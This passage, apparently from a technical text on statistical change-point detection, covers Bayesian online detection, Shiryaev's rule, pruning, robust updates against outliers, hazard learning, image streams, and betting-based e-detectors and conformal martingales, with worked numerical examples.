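The twelve-number stream shows how much this can matter. With a standard normal prior for each mean and a hazard of 0.1, run length 12 has a probability of 19.9% after the last observation, and run length 6, the correct one, has 19.5%. The most probable run length therefore never falls, so the rule raises no alarm. Run lengths 1 to 6 together have 52%, so a rule based on their sum comes closer to an alarm. But the prior already gave them 42%, so the data added only ten percentage points.

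sdt-python's *Source code for sdt.changepoint.bayes_online*, part of an open-source package for data analysis, uses the probability of one particular run length, 3 by default. A user can ask for its local maxima above a chosen threshold, which then count as change-points. Waiting for three observations protects against single odd values, at the price of a delay that the documentation states openly: the program can't detect a change within the last three data points. Setting the wait to zero would return the hazard at every step. The wait doesn't solve the problem of divided probability, however. On the twelve numbers, the probability of run length 3 does have a local maximum three observations after the change, but it is only 16%.

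### Comparison with Shiryaev's rule

Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm when the posterior probability of a change passes a threshold. It uses the same kind of calculation as Bayesian online detection, but also assumes that the analyst knows the distributions before and after the change and that at most one change will occur. The probability that the change has occurred is then the sum of the probabilities of all run lengths shorter than the whole stream.

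Suppose an analyst knows that the mean of the four-number stream is 0 before the change and 4 after it, and gives the change a probability of 0.1 at each step. Shiryaev's posterior probability of a change is 99.7% after the third value. The online Bayesian method, which is given neither mean, assigns 82% to a change before the third value. This probability is lower partly because the method has to spread its prediction for a new run over every plausible mean, so the density at 4 is a seventh of what it is under the true distribution. The old mean is also still uncertain after two observations, which makes the density at 4 without a change eleven times higher than if the mean were known to be 0.

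The gap between Shiryaev's posterior and the product-partition model is wider when the data are weaker. On the twelve numbers, with a change probability of 0.01 per step, Shiryaev's posterior probability of a change reached 78%, while the product-partition model gave a 17% probability that any change had occurred. More baseline data would narrow the gap by making the estimate of the old mean more precise, but the new mean would still be unknown.

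Shiryaev's event, that a change has happened at some point, is also of little use when a stream may change many times, because the prior probability of at least one change approaches 1 as the stream gets longer. Alarm rules for run lengths therefore concentrate on recent changes.

Raising an alarm when the probability of a short run passes a threshold keeps part of Shiryaev's guarantee. With a threshold of 95%, the probability that no change occurred in the last k steps is at most 5% when the alarm sounds, provided that the hazard, the prior for the means and the noise model are correct. The guarantee doesn't cover the mean time to false alarm, which an operator would have to estimate by simulation. Shiryaev's proof of the shortest average delay doesn't apply to these rules either.

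### A restarted version with guarantees

According to Alami and colleagues, nobody had worked out the original algorithm's false alarm rate and detection delay. These are hard to derive because the weight a new run starts with is a sum over all possible partitions of the earlier data, and the number of partitions grows exponentially.

Their version simplifies it. A new run's starting weight is just the probability of the data since the last alarm as a single unbroken run, multiplied by a small constant η that replaces the hazard. The algorithm raises an alarm when any later starting point has more weight than the unbroken run, which happens when the Bayes factor for a single cut exceeds 1/η. It then deletes everything and starts again. The same rule for normal data would need an η above 0.17 to raise an alarm on the twelve numbers, whose largest Bayes factor is 5.9.

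Alami and colleagues prove two results for streams of zeros and ones. If η is small enough, the probability of any false alarm before the change is at most δ, a figure that the analyst chooses. And if the probability of a one changes by Δ after a long stable stretch, the detection delay is roughly

$$\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2\Delta^2}$$

observations. For η = 1/1000 and a change of 0.2, that is 86 observations. The formula has the same structure as Lorden's bound, with 2Δ² in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since 2Δ² is never larger than the divergence, the guaranteed delay may be longer than necessary.

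The experiments don't test these guarantees. In them, Alami and colleagues set η to 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the last restart. They call this a wise choice that satisfies the conditions of both theorems, but the false-alarm theorem requires a much smaller value. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, η would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the delay formula would then give about 275 observations for a change of 0.2 instead of 86.

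The restarted version detected changes slightly sooner than the original algorithm with the most-probable-run rule in simulated streams of 5,000 observations, where changes of different sizes occurred after 10 to 1,000 observations. The original's hazard was one over the length of the whole stream, which made it less likely to start a new run. Without equal false alarm rates, the comparison doesn't show which detector is better. On a stream with three changes, the two detectors' estimates of the last change-point, averaged over 300 repetitions, were almost identical.

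### Three demonstrations

Adams and MacKay applied their algorithm to three real series.

| Series | Model within a run | Prior for the parameter | Mean run length λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,050 nuclear magnetic readings from a well | Normal, changing mean | Mean 115,000, standard deviation 10,000 | 250 readings |
| Daily returns of the Dow Jones index, 3 July 1972 to 30 June 1975 | Normal with mean zero, changing variance | Gamma for the inverse variance, a = 1, b = 0.0001 | 250 trading days |
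| British coal-mine explosions with ten or more deaths, March 1851 to March 1962 | Poisson count per week, changing rate | Gamma for the rate, a = b = 1 | 1,000 weeks |

The well data are the borehole readings that Fearnhead had analysed offline. Adams and MacKay plot 1,100 of them, with the run-length distribution below in shades of grey. The dark band, marking the probable run lengths, climbs steadily and falls back to the bottom where the signal jumps. The forecast's error bars widen after each jump, as they did in the four-number example.

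For the stock returns, the plot marks three events: the conviction of two of Nixon's re-election officials in January 1973, the start of the oil embargo in October 1973 and Nixon's resignation in August 1974. Readers can compare these dates with the drops in run length, but the paper doesn't test whether the drops are closer to the events than expected by chance. Many other news events from those three years might have fitted equally well.

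The mining plot marks 1887, the year of the Coal Mines Regulations Act, in the same way. The prior for this series has a mean of one disaster a week, far above the actual average of 0.03 (191 disasters in about 5,800 weeks). A new run therefore starts by giving a week without a disaster a probability of only one half, although about 97% of weeks have none. This slows the detection of a fall in the rate, because the new run loses probability in weeks without a disaster until its estimate of the rate has fallen far enough.

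The three examples illustrate that the same code can handle a changing mean, variance or rate, and that the results look reasonable to someone who can see the data. The paper doesn't report figures for false alarms, missed changes or detection delays, and doesn't compare the algorithm with a CUSUM or any other detector.

### Cost and pruning

Each observation adds a possible run length, so the time and memory for each step grow in proportion to the number of observations so far, and the total time grows with the square of that number. The full well series needs about 8 million updates, which any computer can do easily, but a stream of a million observations needs 500 billion. The CUSUM and FOCuS need far fewer updates.

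Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the longest run lengths once their total probability falls below a limit such as 0.0001. After a clear change, the old runs soon fall below this limit. The average computation per step is then roughly proportional to the average run length, so with λ = 250 the algorithm would keep a few hundred runs at a time, however long the stream. Discarding runs this way doesn't help when the stream never changes, which is the normal situation for a monitor on a stable system. The longest run then keeps most of the probability, so the algorithm can't discard it, and the computation per step keeps growing.

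Fearnhead and Liu remove improbable candidate change-points of any age, not only the oldest. Their preferred method keeps every candidate whose probability is at least a threshold α. It goes through the rest in order of time, randomly keeps each candidate of probability w with probability w/α, and gives those it keeps the weight α. This leaves every probability unchanged on average. Taking the candidates in order also ensures that a few survive from each stretch of the stream, so if the exact change-point is removed, a close neighbour usually remains.

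They tested it on 35 million bases of human chromosome 1, looking for regions with different proportions of the bases C and G. They first grouped the bases into windows of a few thousand. With α at one in a million, the method kept 117 candidates on average, compared with more than 3,500 for the exact calculation. The analysis took 6 seconds on a desktop computer.

Pruning causes a small error at each step, and the errors can accumulate. With α at one in a million, a single round of pruning can shift the cumulative distribution of the last change-point by no more than about one in a million. Fearnhead and Liu measured the largest gap between the exact and approximate cumulative distributions. Averaged over a simulated stream of autoregressive data, the gap was 0.0000013. On a smooth curve with a few jumps it was 0.013, ten thousand times as large. A candidate change-point can have negligible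 evidence at first and strong evidence later, but by then the algorithm may have permanently deleted it.

| Pruning method | Average error, smooth curve with jumps | Average error, autoregressive data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed α, lottery in order of time | 0.013 | 0.0000013 |
| Fixed α, independent lotteries | 0.020 | 0.0000022 |
| Fixed number of candidates, removed five at a time in order | 0.042 | 0.00022 |
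| Fixed number of candidates, removed one at a time | 0.064 | 0.00035 |

All four methods kept the same number of candidates on average, 43 for the curve and 70 for the autoregressive data. Fixing α worked better than fixing the number of candidates, because approximating the distribution takes many candidates when the last change is uncertain and hardly any just after an obvious one. A live system with a strict time limit per observation may still have to fix the number.

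The analyst can also use stored results to reconstruct earlier changes. Fearnhead and Liu draw the last change-point from the current distribution, then go back to the distribution stored at that time and draw the one before it, and so on to the start. For the four numbers, the first draw puts the last change after the second value with a probability of 95%. The distribution stored at the second observation gives a 95% probability of no earlier change, so the probability of exactly one change, after the second value, is 91%. The procedure gives the same answer as Fearnhead's offline method, but the memory it needs grows with the square of the length of the stream unless pruning keeps the stored distributions short.

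## Outliers, wrong priors and dependent data in the Bayesian online method

Bayesian online change-point detection gives exact probabilities if its model of the data is right. But real data streams contain outliers, successive observations are often correlated, and nobody knows in advance how often changes will occur. Each of these problems can cause false or late alarms, and statisticians have mostly worked on them separately.

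### How one outlier passes for a new run

Suppose 100 observations with noise of standard deviation 1 have averaged 0. The prior for each mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 9, as it was for the stream 0, 0, 4, 4, and the hazard is 1/250. The old run predicts the next value with a variance of only 1.01, because 100 observations give a precise estimate of its mean. A new run predicts from the prior alone, with a variance of 10. The last column below shows the ratio of the two densities multiplied by the prior odds of a change, 1 to 249.

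| Next value | Density, old run | Density, new run | Odds of a new run against the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.00014 | 0.057 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.000000007 | 0.021 | 11,600 |

A single value of 3.9 is enough to make a new run more probable than the old one, because the value is unlikely under the new run but far less likely under the old one.

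Later data may not correct the mistake. If the 6 is an outlier and the next 100 values average 0 again, it is still 2.4 times as probable under the model that the 6 was a separate run of one observation as that nothing changed. The prior probability of two change-points in a row is lower than that of none by a factor of 249², or about 62,000, but the 6 is 2.9 million times as probable under a new run as under the old one.

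Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, argue that heavier-tailed noise, such as Student's t distribution, hardly helps with outliers, because it raises an outlier's density under both runs and only the ratio of the two densities matters. They report simulations in which Student's t and normal noise led to very similar change-points. This can't be true of every model, though. In the example above, Student's t noise with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1 would reduce the ratio at 6 from 2.9 million to about 19, which is too small to outweigh the hazard. They also object, more generally, that the outliers become part of what the model has to describe, which inflates its forecast errors, and that Student's t suits only continuous, symmetric noise.

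### The β-divergence update

Knoblauch and colleagues keep the ordinary noise model and change how strongly an observation counts. Wherever the recursion multiplies by a predictive density f(x), their version multiplies by

$$\exp\Bigl\{\tfrac{1}{\beta}f(x)^{\beta}-\tfrac{1}{1+\beta}\int f(z)^{1+\beta}\,dz\Bigr\}$$

The name comes from the β-divergence, which replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distance between distributions. As β shrinks to zero, the update becomes the standard one. The logarithm of a density falls without limit as the density approaches zero, but f(x)^β/β can't fall below zero, so one badly predicted value can count against a run only to a limited extent.

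With β = 0.15, the value 6 favours the new run by a factor of 31 instead of 2.9 million, and no other value favours it by more. A hazard of 1/250 requires a factor of 249, so in this example no single observation can make a new run more probable than the old one. If the next value is also 6, the odds rise to about 20 to 1 in favour of a change, so the protection delays detection of a shift of this size by one observation. The protection also depends on the hazard, because at a hazard of 0.1 a factor of 9 is enough and the method would again mistake the outlier for a change.

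Knoblauch and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Bayesian linear regression. If the predictive variance stays above some positive minimum, the analyst can choose β and the hazard so that a single observation never makes a change more probable than no change.

A second β protects the estimates of each run's parameters. An observation's influence on them grows with its distance from the mean, as usual, but only up to a point, after which it declines. This update has no exact formula, so the algorithm searches numerically for the closest distribution of the usual type. It must update this approximation for every run length it keeps, after every observation. To save time, it runs a full search only at intervals while a run is short, and otherwise makes small corrections based on random samples of recent data. It also adjusts both βs as data arrive, to reduce its forecast errors.

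The main test used the 4,050 well readings with their outliers left in, although most earlier studies had removed them. Under the standard method, zero was the most probable run length 145 times. (In this version, a run length of zero means that the latest observation began a new run, so its probability does respond to the data.) Declaring a change-point at each of those times gave a false discovery rate (the share of declared changes that are false) of more than 90%. Declaring only the changes in the most probable partition still mislabelled eight outliers as changes, and the false discovery rate was above 40%. The robust version mislabelled none and lowered the squared forecast error by 10%. It took up to half a second per observation, which is fine for daily data but too slow for a fast sensor.

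These false discovery rates depend on which jumps one counts as outliers. The robust partition matches the one Fearnhead and Rigaill obtained with their bounded loss, but that method was also designed to ignore brief jumps, so the agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

### The faster score-matching update

Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, remove the numerical search. They replace the likelihood with a loss based on the score, here the slope of the log density with respect to the observation. The loss measures how far the model's slopes are from those of the true distribution, with a weight w(x) that analysts can make small for extreme values. For many common models the loss is quadratic in the parameters, so a normal prior gives a normal posterior that can be updated with simple algebra.

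For a normal mean with unit noise, the algorithm stores the precision of its estimate (one over the variance) and the product of precision and mean. An observation x changes them by

$$\text{precision: }+2\omega\,w(x),\qquad \text{precision}\times\text{mean: }+2\omega\,\bigl(w(x)\,x-w'(x)\bigr)$$

where ω is a learning rate and w′ is the derivative of w. With ω = ½ and w = 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary Bayesian update, in which the outlier 6 adds 1 to the precision and 6 to the product. With w(x) = 1/(1 + x²), the form that Altamirano and colleagues recommend when the data centre on zero, the outlier adds 0.03 and 0.17.

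Altamirano and colleagues prove that a single contaminating value, however extreme, has a bounded effect on a run's parameters. The β-divergence theorem instead limits the odds of a change. Their score-matching version still multiplies by ordinary predictive densities, so the evidence that it resists false change-points comes mainly from experiments.

One experiment simulated ten streams of 600 observations, each with six change-points and 2% outliers:

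| | Score-matching version | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of declared changes that were real | 91% | 60% |
| Share of real changes found | 88% | 83% |
| Average detection delay, in observations | 1.6 | 1.05 |

Altamirano and colleagues conclude that robustness causes no extra delay, but the delay varied so much between streams that ten are too few to establish this. The average delay was about 0.6 observations longer with the robust method.

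They also ran both methods on minute-by-minute values of the Dow Jones index from the day in April 2013 when a hacked Associated Press account reported explosions at the White House. The index fell 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard method declared three changes and the robust one declared none. Both methods detected the lasting fall in cryptocurrency prices when the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Whether the flash crash should count as a change depends on the user, since a trader might well want an alarm for it.

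On the well readings, the score-matching version found almost the same changes as the β-divergence version in about a tenth of the time. For one-dimensional data with an exact predictive formula, it was as fast as the standard method. However, the experiments centred the weights on parameters estimated from the complete series, which an online monitor wouldn't have. Altamirano and colleagues say the results were not very sensitive to this choice. They set the learning rate from the first observations in the stream, so outliers there could distort it.

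### Outliers as a separate state

The model can also include outliers explicitly. In *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers*, Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues (2021) assume that each observation has a small probability of coming from a fixed outlier distribution, and that the existing run continues after an outlier. They developed this for satellite measurements of forest, where clouds that the filters fail to remove produce isolated spikes.

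In the example with 100 values around 0, suppose that outliers have a probability of 1% and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100. When the 6 arrives, an outlier is about 4 times as probable as a new run, so the model needs another observation to distinguish them with confidence. If the next value is 0, an outlier becomes about 2,500 times as probable as a new run. If it is another 6, a new run becomes about 200 times as probable as two outliers in a row.

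The drawback is that the algorithm has to consider combinations of run lengths and outlier positions. Wendelberger and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by tracking only the most recent outlier and checking only recent suspected outliers. Unlike the β-divergence and score-matching updates, their method also requires a description of the outliers in advance. For clouds over a forest, such a description is easy to obtain from old images.

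### Learning the hazard

Setting the hazard too low delays detection, and setting it too high increases false alarms. *Bayesian On-line Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) presents an algorithm that infers the hazard from the data.

If the hazard is constant, all the information about it is in the number of past change-points. A suitable prior is a beta distribution, which works like a number of imaginary earlier steps. With a prior worth one change in ten steps, a stream with a change-points in n steps has an estimated hazard of

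$$\frac{a+1}{n+10}$$

Before any data, this is 10%. After 100 steps it is 0.9% if nothing has changed and 19% if there have been 20 changes.

The algorithm can't observe the number of changes, so it must store a probability for every combination of run length and number of changes. After 1,000 observations there are about 500,000 combinations, compared with 1,001 run lengths when the hazard is fixed. Without pruning, the work per observation grows with the square of the stream's length. The method of Wilson and colleagues also covers more complicated hazards, such as one that itself changes.

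*Evidence accumulation and change rate inference* (2016) covers the case where a process switches among a limited number of known states. The observer tracks the current state together with the number of changes, which is simpler than earlier algorithms, but the storage needed still grows rapidly with the number of states. An approximation that keeps only summary statistics needs less storage but is somewhat less accurate, and it works best when the measurement noise isn't too large.

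An alternative that takes less computation is to keep a single estimate of the hazard and adjust it after each observation in the direction that would have improved the forecast. The recursion can also update the derivatives this requires, so the method stores only a few more numbers for each run length. It doesn't account for uncertainty about the hazard, which matters most early in a stream, when there have been few changes to learn from.

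Learning the hazard can also make outliers more harmful. If the algorithm treats an outlier as a separate run, it counts two changes. In a stream that has been stable for 100 steps, this triples the estimated hazard from 0.9% to 2.7%, so the algorithm needs less evidence to mistake the next outlier for a change. An analyst who expects outliers should deal with them before estimating the hazard from the data.

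### The prior for a new run and the noise level

A very wide prior for the parameters makes every new run less probable, just as it made every extra change less probable in Fearnhead's offline analysis. In the example with the long run around 0, suppose the mean really moves and the next value is 4. The density of that value under a new run is 0.057 with a prior standard deviation of 3, 0.013 with 30, and 0.0013 with 300. At these large widths, widening the prior tenfold delays detection as much as dividing the hazard by ten. A prior that is too narrow also lowers the density, to 0.0006 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

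Misjudging the noise level has an even larger effect on false alarms. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as the model assumes, a value beyond the cut-off of 3.9 occurs about once in 9,000 observations. If the actual standard deviation is 1.5, such a value occurs about once in 100. A model that estimates the variance within each run is less vulnerable to this error, but early in a run it is less clear which values are unusual.

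### Dependent data

The standard method assumes that the observations within a run are independent once their distribution is known. But temperatures, prices and server loads usually depend on their recent past, and a model that ignores this dependence can flag ordinary fluctuations as a series of changes.

An autoregressive model predicts each observation from the preceding ones. In its simplest form,

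$$x_t=c+\varphi x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where εₜ is independent noise. With φ = 0.9, c = 0 and noise of standard deviation 1, the stream itself has a standard deviation of 2.3 and may stay well above or below its mean for many observations. An independent model could take each such stretch for a new level. The autoregressive model expects it, and responds only if c, φ or the noise changes. Because this is a linear regression on past values, the predictive distributions still have exact formulas, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

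In 2010, Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen introduced a more flexible model that treats each run as a Gaussian process. The analyst specifies how strongly any two observations are correlated, usually as a function of the time between them, so the model can describe smooth trends or seasonal cycles. But the forecast for a run then depends on all its observations, not just a short summary, and the computation needed to update it typically grows with the square of the run length. Knoblauch and colleagues note that the flexibility does not protect against outliers, and that Gaussian-process models had the same problem on the well readings.

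An analyst may not know which model is right, and the answer may differ between runs. Knoblauch and Damoulas (2018), in *Spatio-temporal Bayesian On-line Changepoint Detection with Model Selection*, let the algorithm decide by tracking a probability for each combination of run length and model. When a run continues, its model m stays the same:

$$P(r_t=r+1,\,m,\,x_{1:t})=P(r_{t-1}=r,\,m,\,x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r,m)}\;\bigl(1-H(r+1)\bigr)$$

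Here π is the predictive density under model m. When a run ends, the next one draws its model from a prior distribution over the candidates. With five candidate models, the algorithm needs roughly five times as much computation as with one.

Adding a second model can reverse the conclusion drawn from the six numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Suppose the only available model is a constant level with unit noise, the prior for each level has variance 9 and the hazard is 0.1. A change after the third value is then 14 times as probable as no change. Now suppose a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus unit noise, is also available, and both models have equal prior probability. One uninterrupted random walk is then about 240 times as probable as two constant levels with a change between them. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose of the monitor. If the steady rise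 comes from a machine that is slowly overheating, the random walk accounts for the rise without a change point, so the monitor misses the problem that the operator wanted to detect.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas combined model choice with the β-divergence update on nitrogen oxide levels from 29 stations in London. Their models predicted each station's level from past levels there and at neighbouring stations. The robust method declared one change, which corresponds to the introduction of the congestion charge on 17 February 2003. They reported a false discovery rate of more than 90% for the standard method. This rate was calculated as if the charge were the only real change, although weather or roadworks might also have altered the pattern. The average probability that the robust method assigned to the next observation was 10% higher than the standard method's. This improvement in forecasts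 is firmer evidence, because measuring it doesn't require a list of true changes.

The many variants make it hard to see which parts matter. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024) propose a common framework, BONE, in which a method is a combination of three modelling choices. These include the model for the measurements, which may be a neural network, and the process that describes how the environment changes.

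The original algorithm had no known false alarm rate, and none of these repairs provides one. Alami and colleagues proved guarantees for their restarted version, but only for independent zeros and ones, so the guarantees don't cover correlated measurements or streams with outliers.

### A benchmark with human annotations

Most of these studies test a new method on a few series chosen by its inventors. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, Van den Burg and Williams (2020) collected 37 series from different fields, had five people mark the change-points in each, and scored 14 algorithms against the annotations. According to Wendelberger and colleagues, the Bayesian online method with optimised settings performed best on the multivariate series.

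This is good evidence that the method can find the changes that people see, but weaker evidence about how it would perform on a new stream. Finding the best settings requires annotated data, which a live monitor seldom has, and the examples above show how much the hazard, the prior and the noise level can affect the result. Human annotations are also an imperfect standard for online detection, because a person who sees the complete series can easily ignore a spike that goes away, whereas an online method has to respond before the later data arrive.

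### BLAST and streams of images

An image is a single observation with thousands of values, which makes the prior harder to choose and the computation harder. A street camera with 50 × 40 pixels produces 2,000 numbers per frame, and neighbouring pixels are strongly related. *BLAST* applies the Bayesian online method to image streams by learning the prior for a new run from old images.

The model treats each frame as a fixed underlying image plus independent noise in every pixel. Its prior for the underlying image comes from a small network of 3 × 3 filters, fitted to a few dozen reference images. The filters capture how pixels relate to their neighbours, so the prior gives higher probability to images with edges and textures like those in the references. The network is linear, so the prior is still a normal distribution and the usual exact updates apply.

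Those updates require inverting a matrix with one row and one column per pixel, and doing this directly takes work proportional to the cube of the number of pixels. But each new frame only adds the same constant to every diagonal entry of the precision matrix, so *BLAST* decomposes the prior's matrix once, before monitoring begins. After that, each run length takes work proportional to the square of the number of pixels. For 2,000 pixels, that is about 4 million operations instead of 8 billion, ignoring constant factors. The paper reports that computing the run-length distribution for images of this size takes seconds, which may still be too slow for video at full speed.

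The simulations used 100 noisy images of 25 × 25 pixels. About halfway through, the spatial correlation, the edges or the brightness of one block changed. The run length fell promptly in all three cases. The same algorithm with a prior that ignores relations between pixels reacted considerably later to the change in correlation and slightly later to the other two, so learning the image structure helped. A competing method based on distances between samples was slow to detect the changes in correlation and edges but quick to detect the change in brightness.

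On 35 frames from a real street camera, *BLAST* reacted soon after a car entered the scene. The run length then stayed near zero as the car moved, because every frame differed from the one before. For a test on metal printing, the researchers created a stream by adding artificial noise to two real thermal images, one from normal operation and one with the laser moving too fast. *BLAST* detected the switch between them promptly, as did two of its three competitors.

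The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate detection delays at matched false alarm rates. In the simulations, the reference images came from the same model as the images before the change, and in the printing test they were noisy copies of the normal image. A camera whose lighting and weather differ from those in its reference images would be a harder test, because the algorithm might flag those differences as a change.

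## Detectors that need no model of the data

*BLAST* can monitor images because its prior describes how the pixels in a normal frame are related. Nobody can write down a comparable distribution for restaurant reviews, clinical notes or server logs, and without densities for the data before and after the change, an analyst can't compute a likelihood ratio. Detectors for such data replace the likelihood ratio with the winnings from a bet, which requires much less knowledge of the baseline.

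### Testing by betting

Suppose a hospital rates every answer from a software system on a scale from 0 (no errors) to 1 (useless), and all it knows about the baseline is that the ratings average at most 0.5. A bettor who suspects that the answers have become worse starts with one unit of wealth. Before each rating x arrives, the bettor chooses a stake λ, and the rating then multiplies the wealth by

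$$L=1+\lambda\,(x-0.5)$$

If nothing has changed, L averages at most 1, so no choice of stakes makes the wealth grow on average. If the ratings have risen to an average of 0.8, a stake of 1 increases the wealth by an average of 30% per observation. Growing wealth is therefore evidence of a change. The stake can't exceed 2, because a larger stake could make the wealth negative. At a stake of 2, a single rating of 0 reduces the wealth to zero.

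Ville's inequality (1939) limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches c under the baseline to at most 1/c, however long the game lasts. An alarm set to go off at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. A likelihood ratio is also a fair bet, so Wald's limit of 1/B is a special case.

The ratings can vary in spread and depend on one another, as long as the expected value of each rating, given everything before it, is never above 0.5.

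### E-detectors

A bettor who plays for a long time before the change usually loses most of the money. With a stake of 1, a rating of 0.2 followed by one of 0.8 leaves 0.7 × 1.3 = 91% of the money, although the two ratings average 0.5. When the change comes, the bettor first has to win back the losses, and Wald's test has the same problem on a changing stream.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new game before every observation, each with one fresh unit of wealth. The total wealth of all the games follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, and the wealth of the richest game follows a form of the CUSUM:

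$$M_t^{\text{SR}}=L_t\,\bigl(M_{t-1}^{\text{SR}}+1\bigr),\qquad M_t^{\text{CU}}=L_t\,\max\bigl(M_{t-1}^{\text{CU}},\,1\bigr)$$

Both start at 0. The table shows three steps with a stake of 1.

| Observation | Rating | L | Single game from the start | CUSUM form | Shiryaev–Roberts form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × (0 + 1) = 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.12 | 1.4 × 1 = 1.4 | 1.4 × (0.8 + 1) = 2.52 |
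| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.68 | 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 | 1.5 × (2.52 + 1) = 5.28 |

After the third rating, the three games hold 1.68, 2.1 and 1.5 units, which add up to 5.28.

Both statistics are e-detectors. An e-detector is a non-negative statistic M whose expected value at any stopping time τ is at most the expected stopping time when nothing has changed:

$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]$$

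A stopping time τ is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only the data so far. The total wealth meets the condition because the bettor has paid in τ units by time τ, and fair games don't increase that amount on average. The richest game never holds more than the total, so it meets the condition too.

The guarantee against false alarms follows in two lines, much as it did for the original Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Let τ be the first time that M reaches 1/α. If M might never reach it, the mean time to false alarm is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise M is at least 1/α at the alarm, so

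$$\frac1\alpha\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]$$

A threshold of 1,000 guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 observations, so the analyst can choose the threshold without simulating the baseline or solving an integral equation.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a long mean time to false alarm doesn't rule out early false alarms. With an e-detector, the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is also at most αm, which follows from applying the definition at the alarm or at observation m, whichever comes first. With a threshold of 1/α = 10,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 observations is at most 1%.

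At the same threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts form, which uses the total across all games, always raises the alarm at least as soon as the CUSUM form, which uses only the richest game. If every L is 1, the total after n observations is n, but the richest game stays at 1. A threshold of 1/α can therefore be far too cautious for the CUSUM form, and lowering it safely requires knowledge of the baseline that the analyst may not have. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form for this reason.

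They applied their method to the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. Their baseline was any sequence of games with an average difference of at most −1, and they looked for a rise above +1. Their only other assumption was that no difference exceeds 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the detector raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The example shows where the method is useful, since the data fit no simple model. However, one data stream with a well-known change is little evidence about typical detection delays.

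The analyst still has to say which distributions count as normal. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the distributions before and after the change are unknown and belong to the same class.

### From ranks to bets

Betting on ranks does not require even a known limit on the average. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the newest of n values is equally likely to take any of the n places in the ranking. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable.

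Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use this to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. They first give each observation a score s, such as the difference between the true value and the model's prediction. The conformal p-value is the position of the newest score among all the scores so far:

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i:s_i<s_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i:s_i=s_n\}}{n}$$

Here i runs from 1 to n, and θₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that fills the gaps between ranks. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The bettor bets that they are not uniform. The factor 1 + (p − 0.5) increases the bettor's wealth when recent scores are high, and 1 − (p − 0.5) increases it when they are low. This wealth is called a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one.

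We can treat the twelve-number stream as scores and set every θ to 0.5. The first six p-values are 0.50, 0.25, 0.83, 0.38, 0.50 and 0.25, and the last six are 0.93, 0.81, 0.94, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.88. A bettor who always bets on high p-values has 0.66 units after the sixth observation and 3.9 after the twelfth, so the last six multiply the wealth by 5.9. The likelihood ratio for the same six values was e^4.8, or about 122, but computing it required knowing both distributions. The gap is partly due to the cautious betting, which can't gain more than 50% on any observation.

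Vovk and colleagues don't assume they know the direction of the change, so they divide the wealth equally among three accounts. One bets on high p-values, one bets on low ones, and one doesn't bet. Before each observation they pool 1% of the wealth and share it equally among the accounts, so none runs out. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), Vovk and co-authors proposed conformal martingales in 2003, and Ho first used them to detect change-points in 2005.

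In the main experiment, a model learned to predict the quality of white wines and then received red ones. Over 1,000 simulations, the CUSUM form with a threshold of 10,000 had these median delays:

| Score | Median delay, in wines |
|---|---|
| Error of a neural network, with its sign | 55 |
| Error of the same network, without its sign | 88 |
| Error of a support vector model, with its sign | 156 |
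| Error of the same model, without its sign | 721 |
| Distance to the nearest wine in the training data | 29 |

The choice of score matters a great deal, and the false-alarm guarantee does not help with it. The quickest score does not use the wine's quality, so its alarm shows only that the inputs are new, and the model's predictions might still be good.

Ranking against all past data also has a drawback, which Vovk and colleagues call decay. After a change, each observation is ranked against more and more data from the new distribution. Suppose six old values precede the change and every new value exceeds all of them. By the hundredth observation, the p-value is almost uniform, ranging from 0.06 to 1, and the wealth stops growing. A detector with little data from before a change may therefore miss the change if it doesn't detect it quickly.

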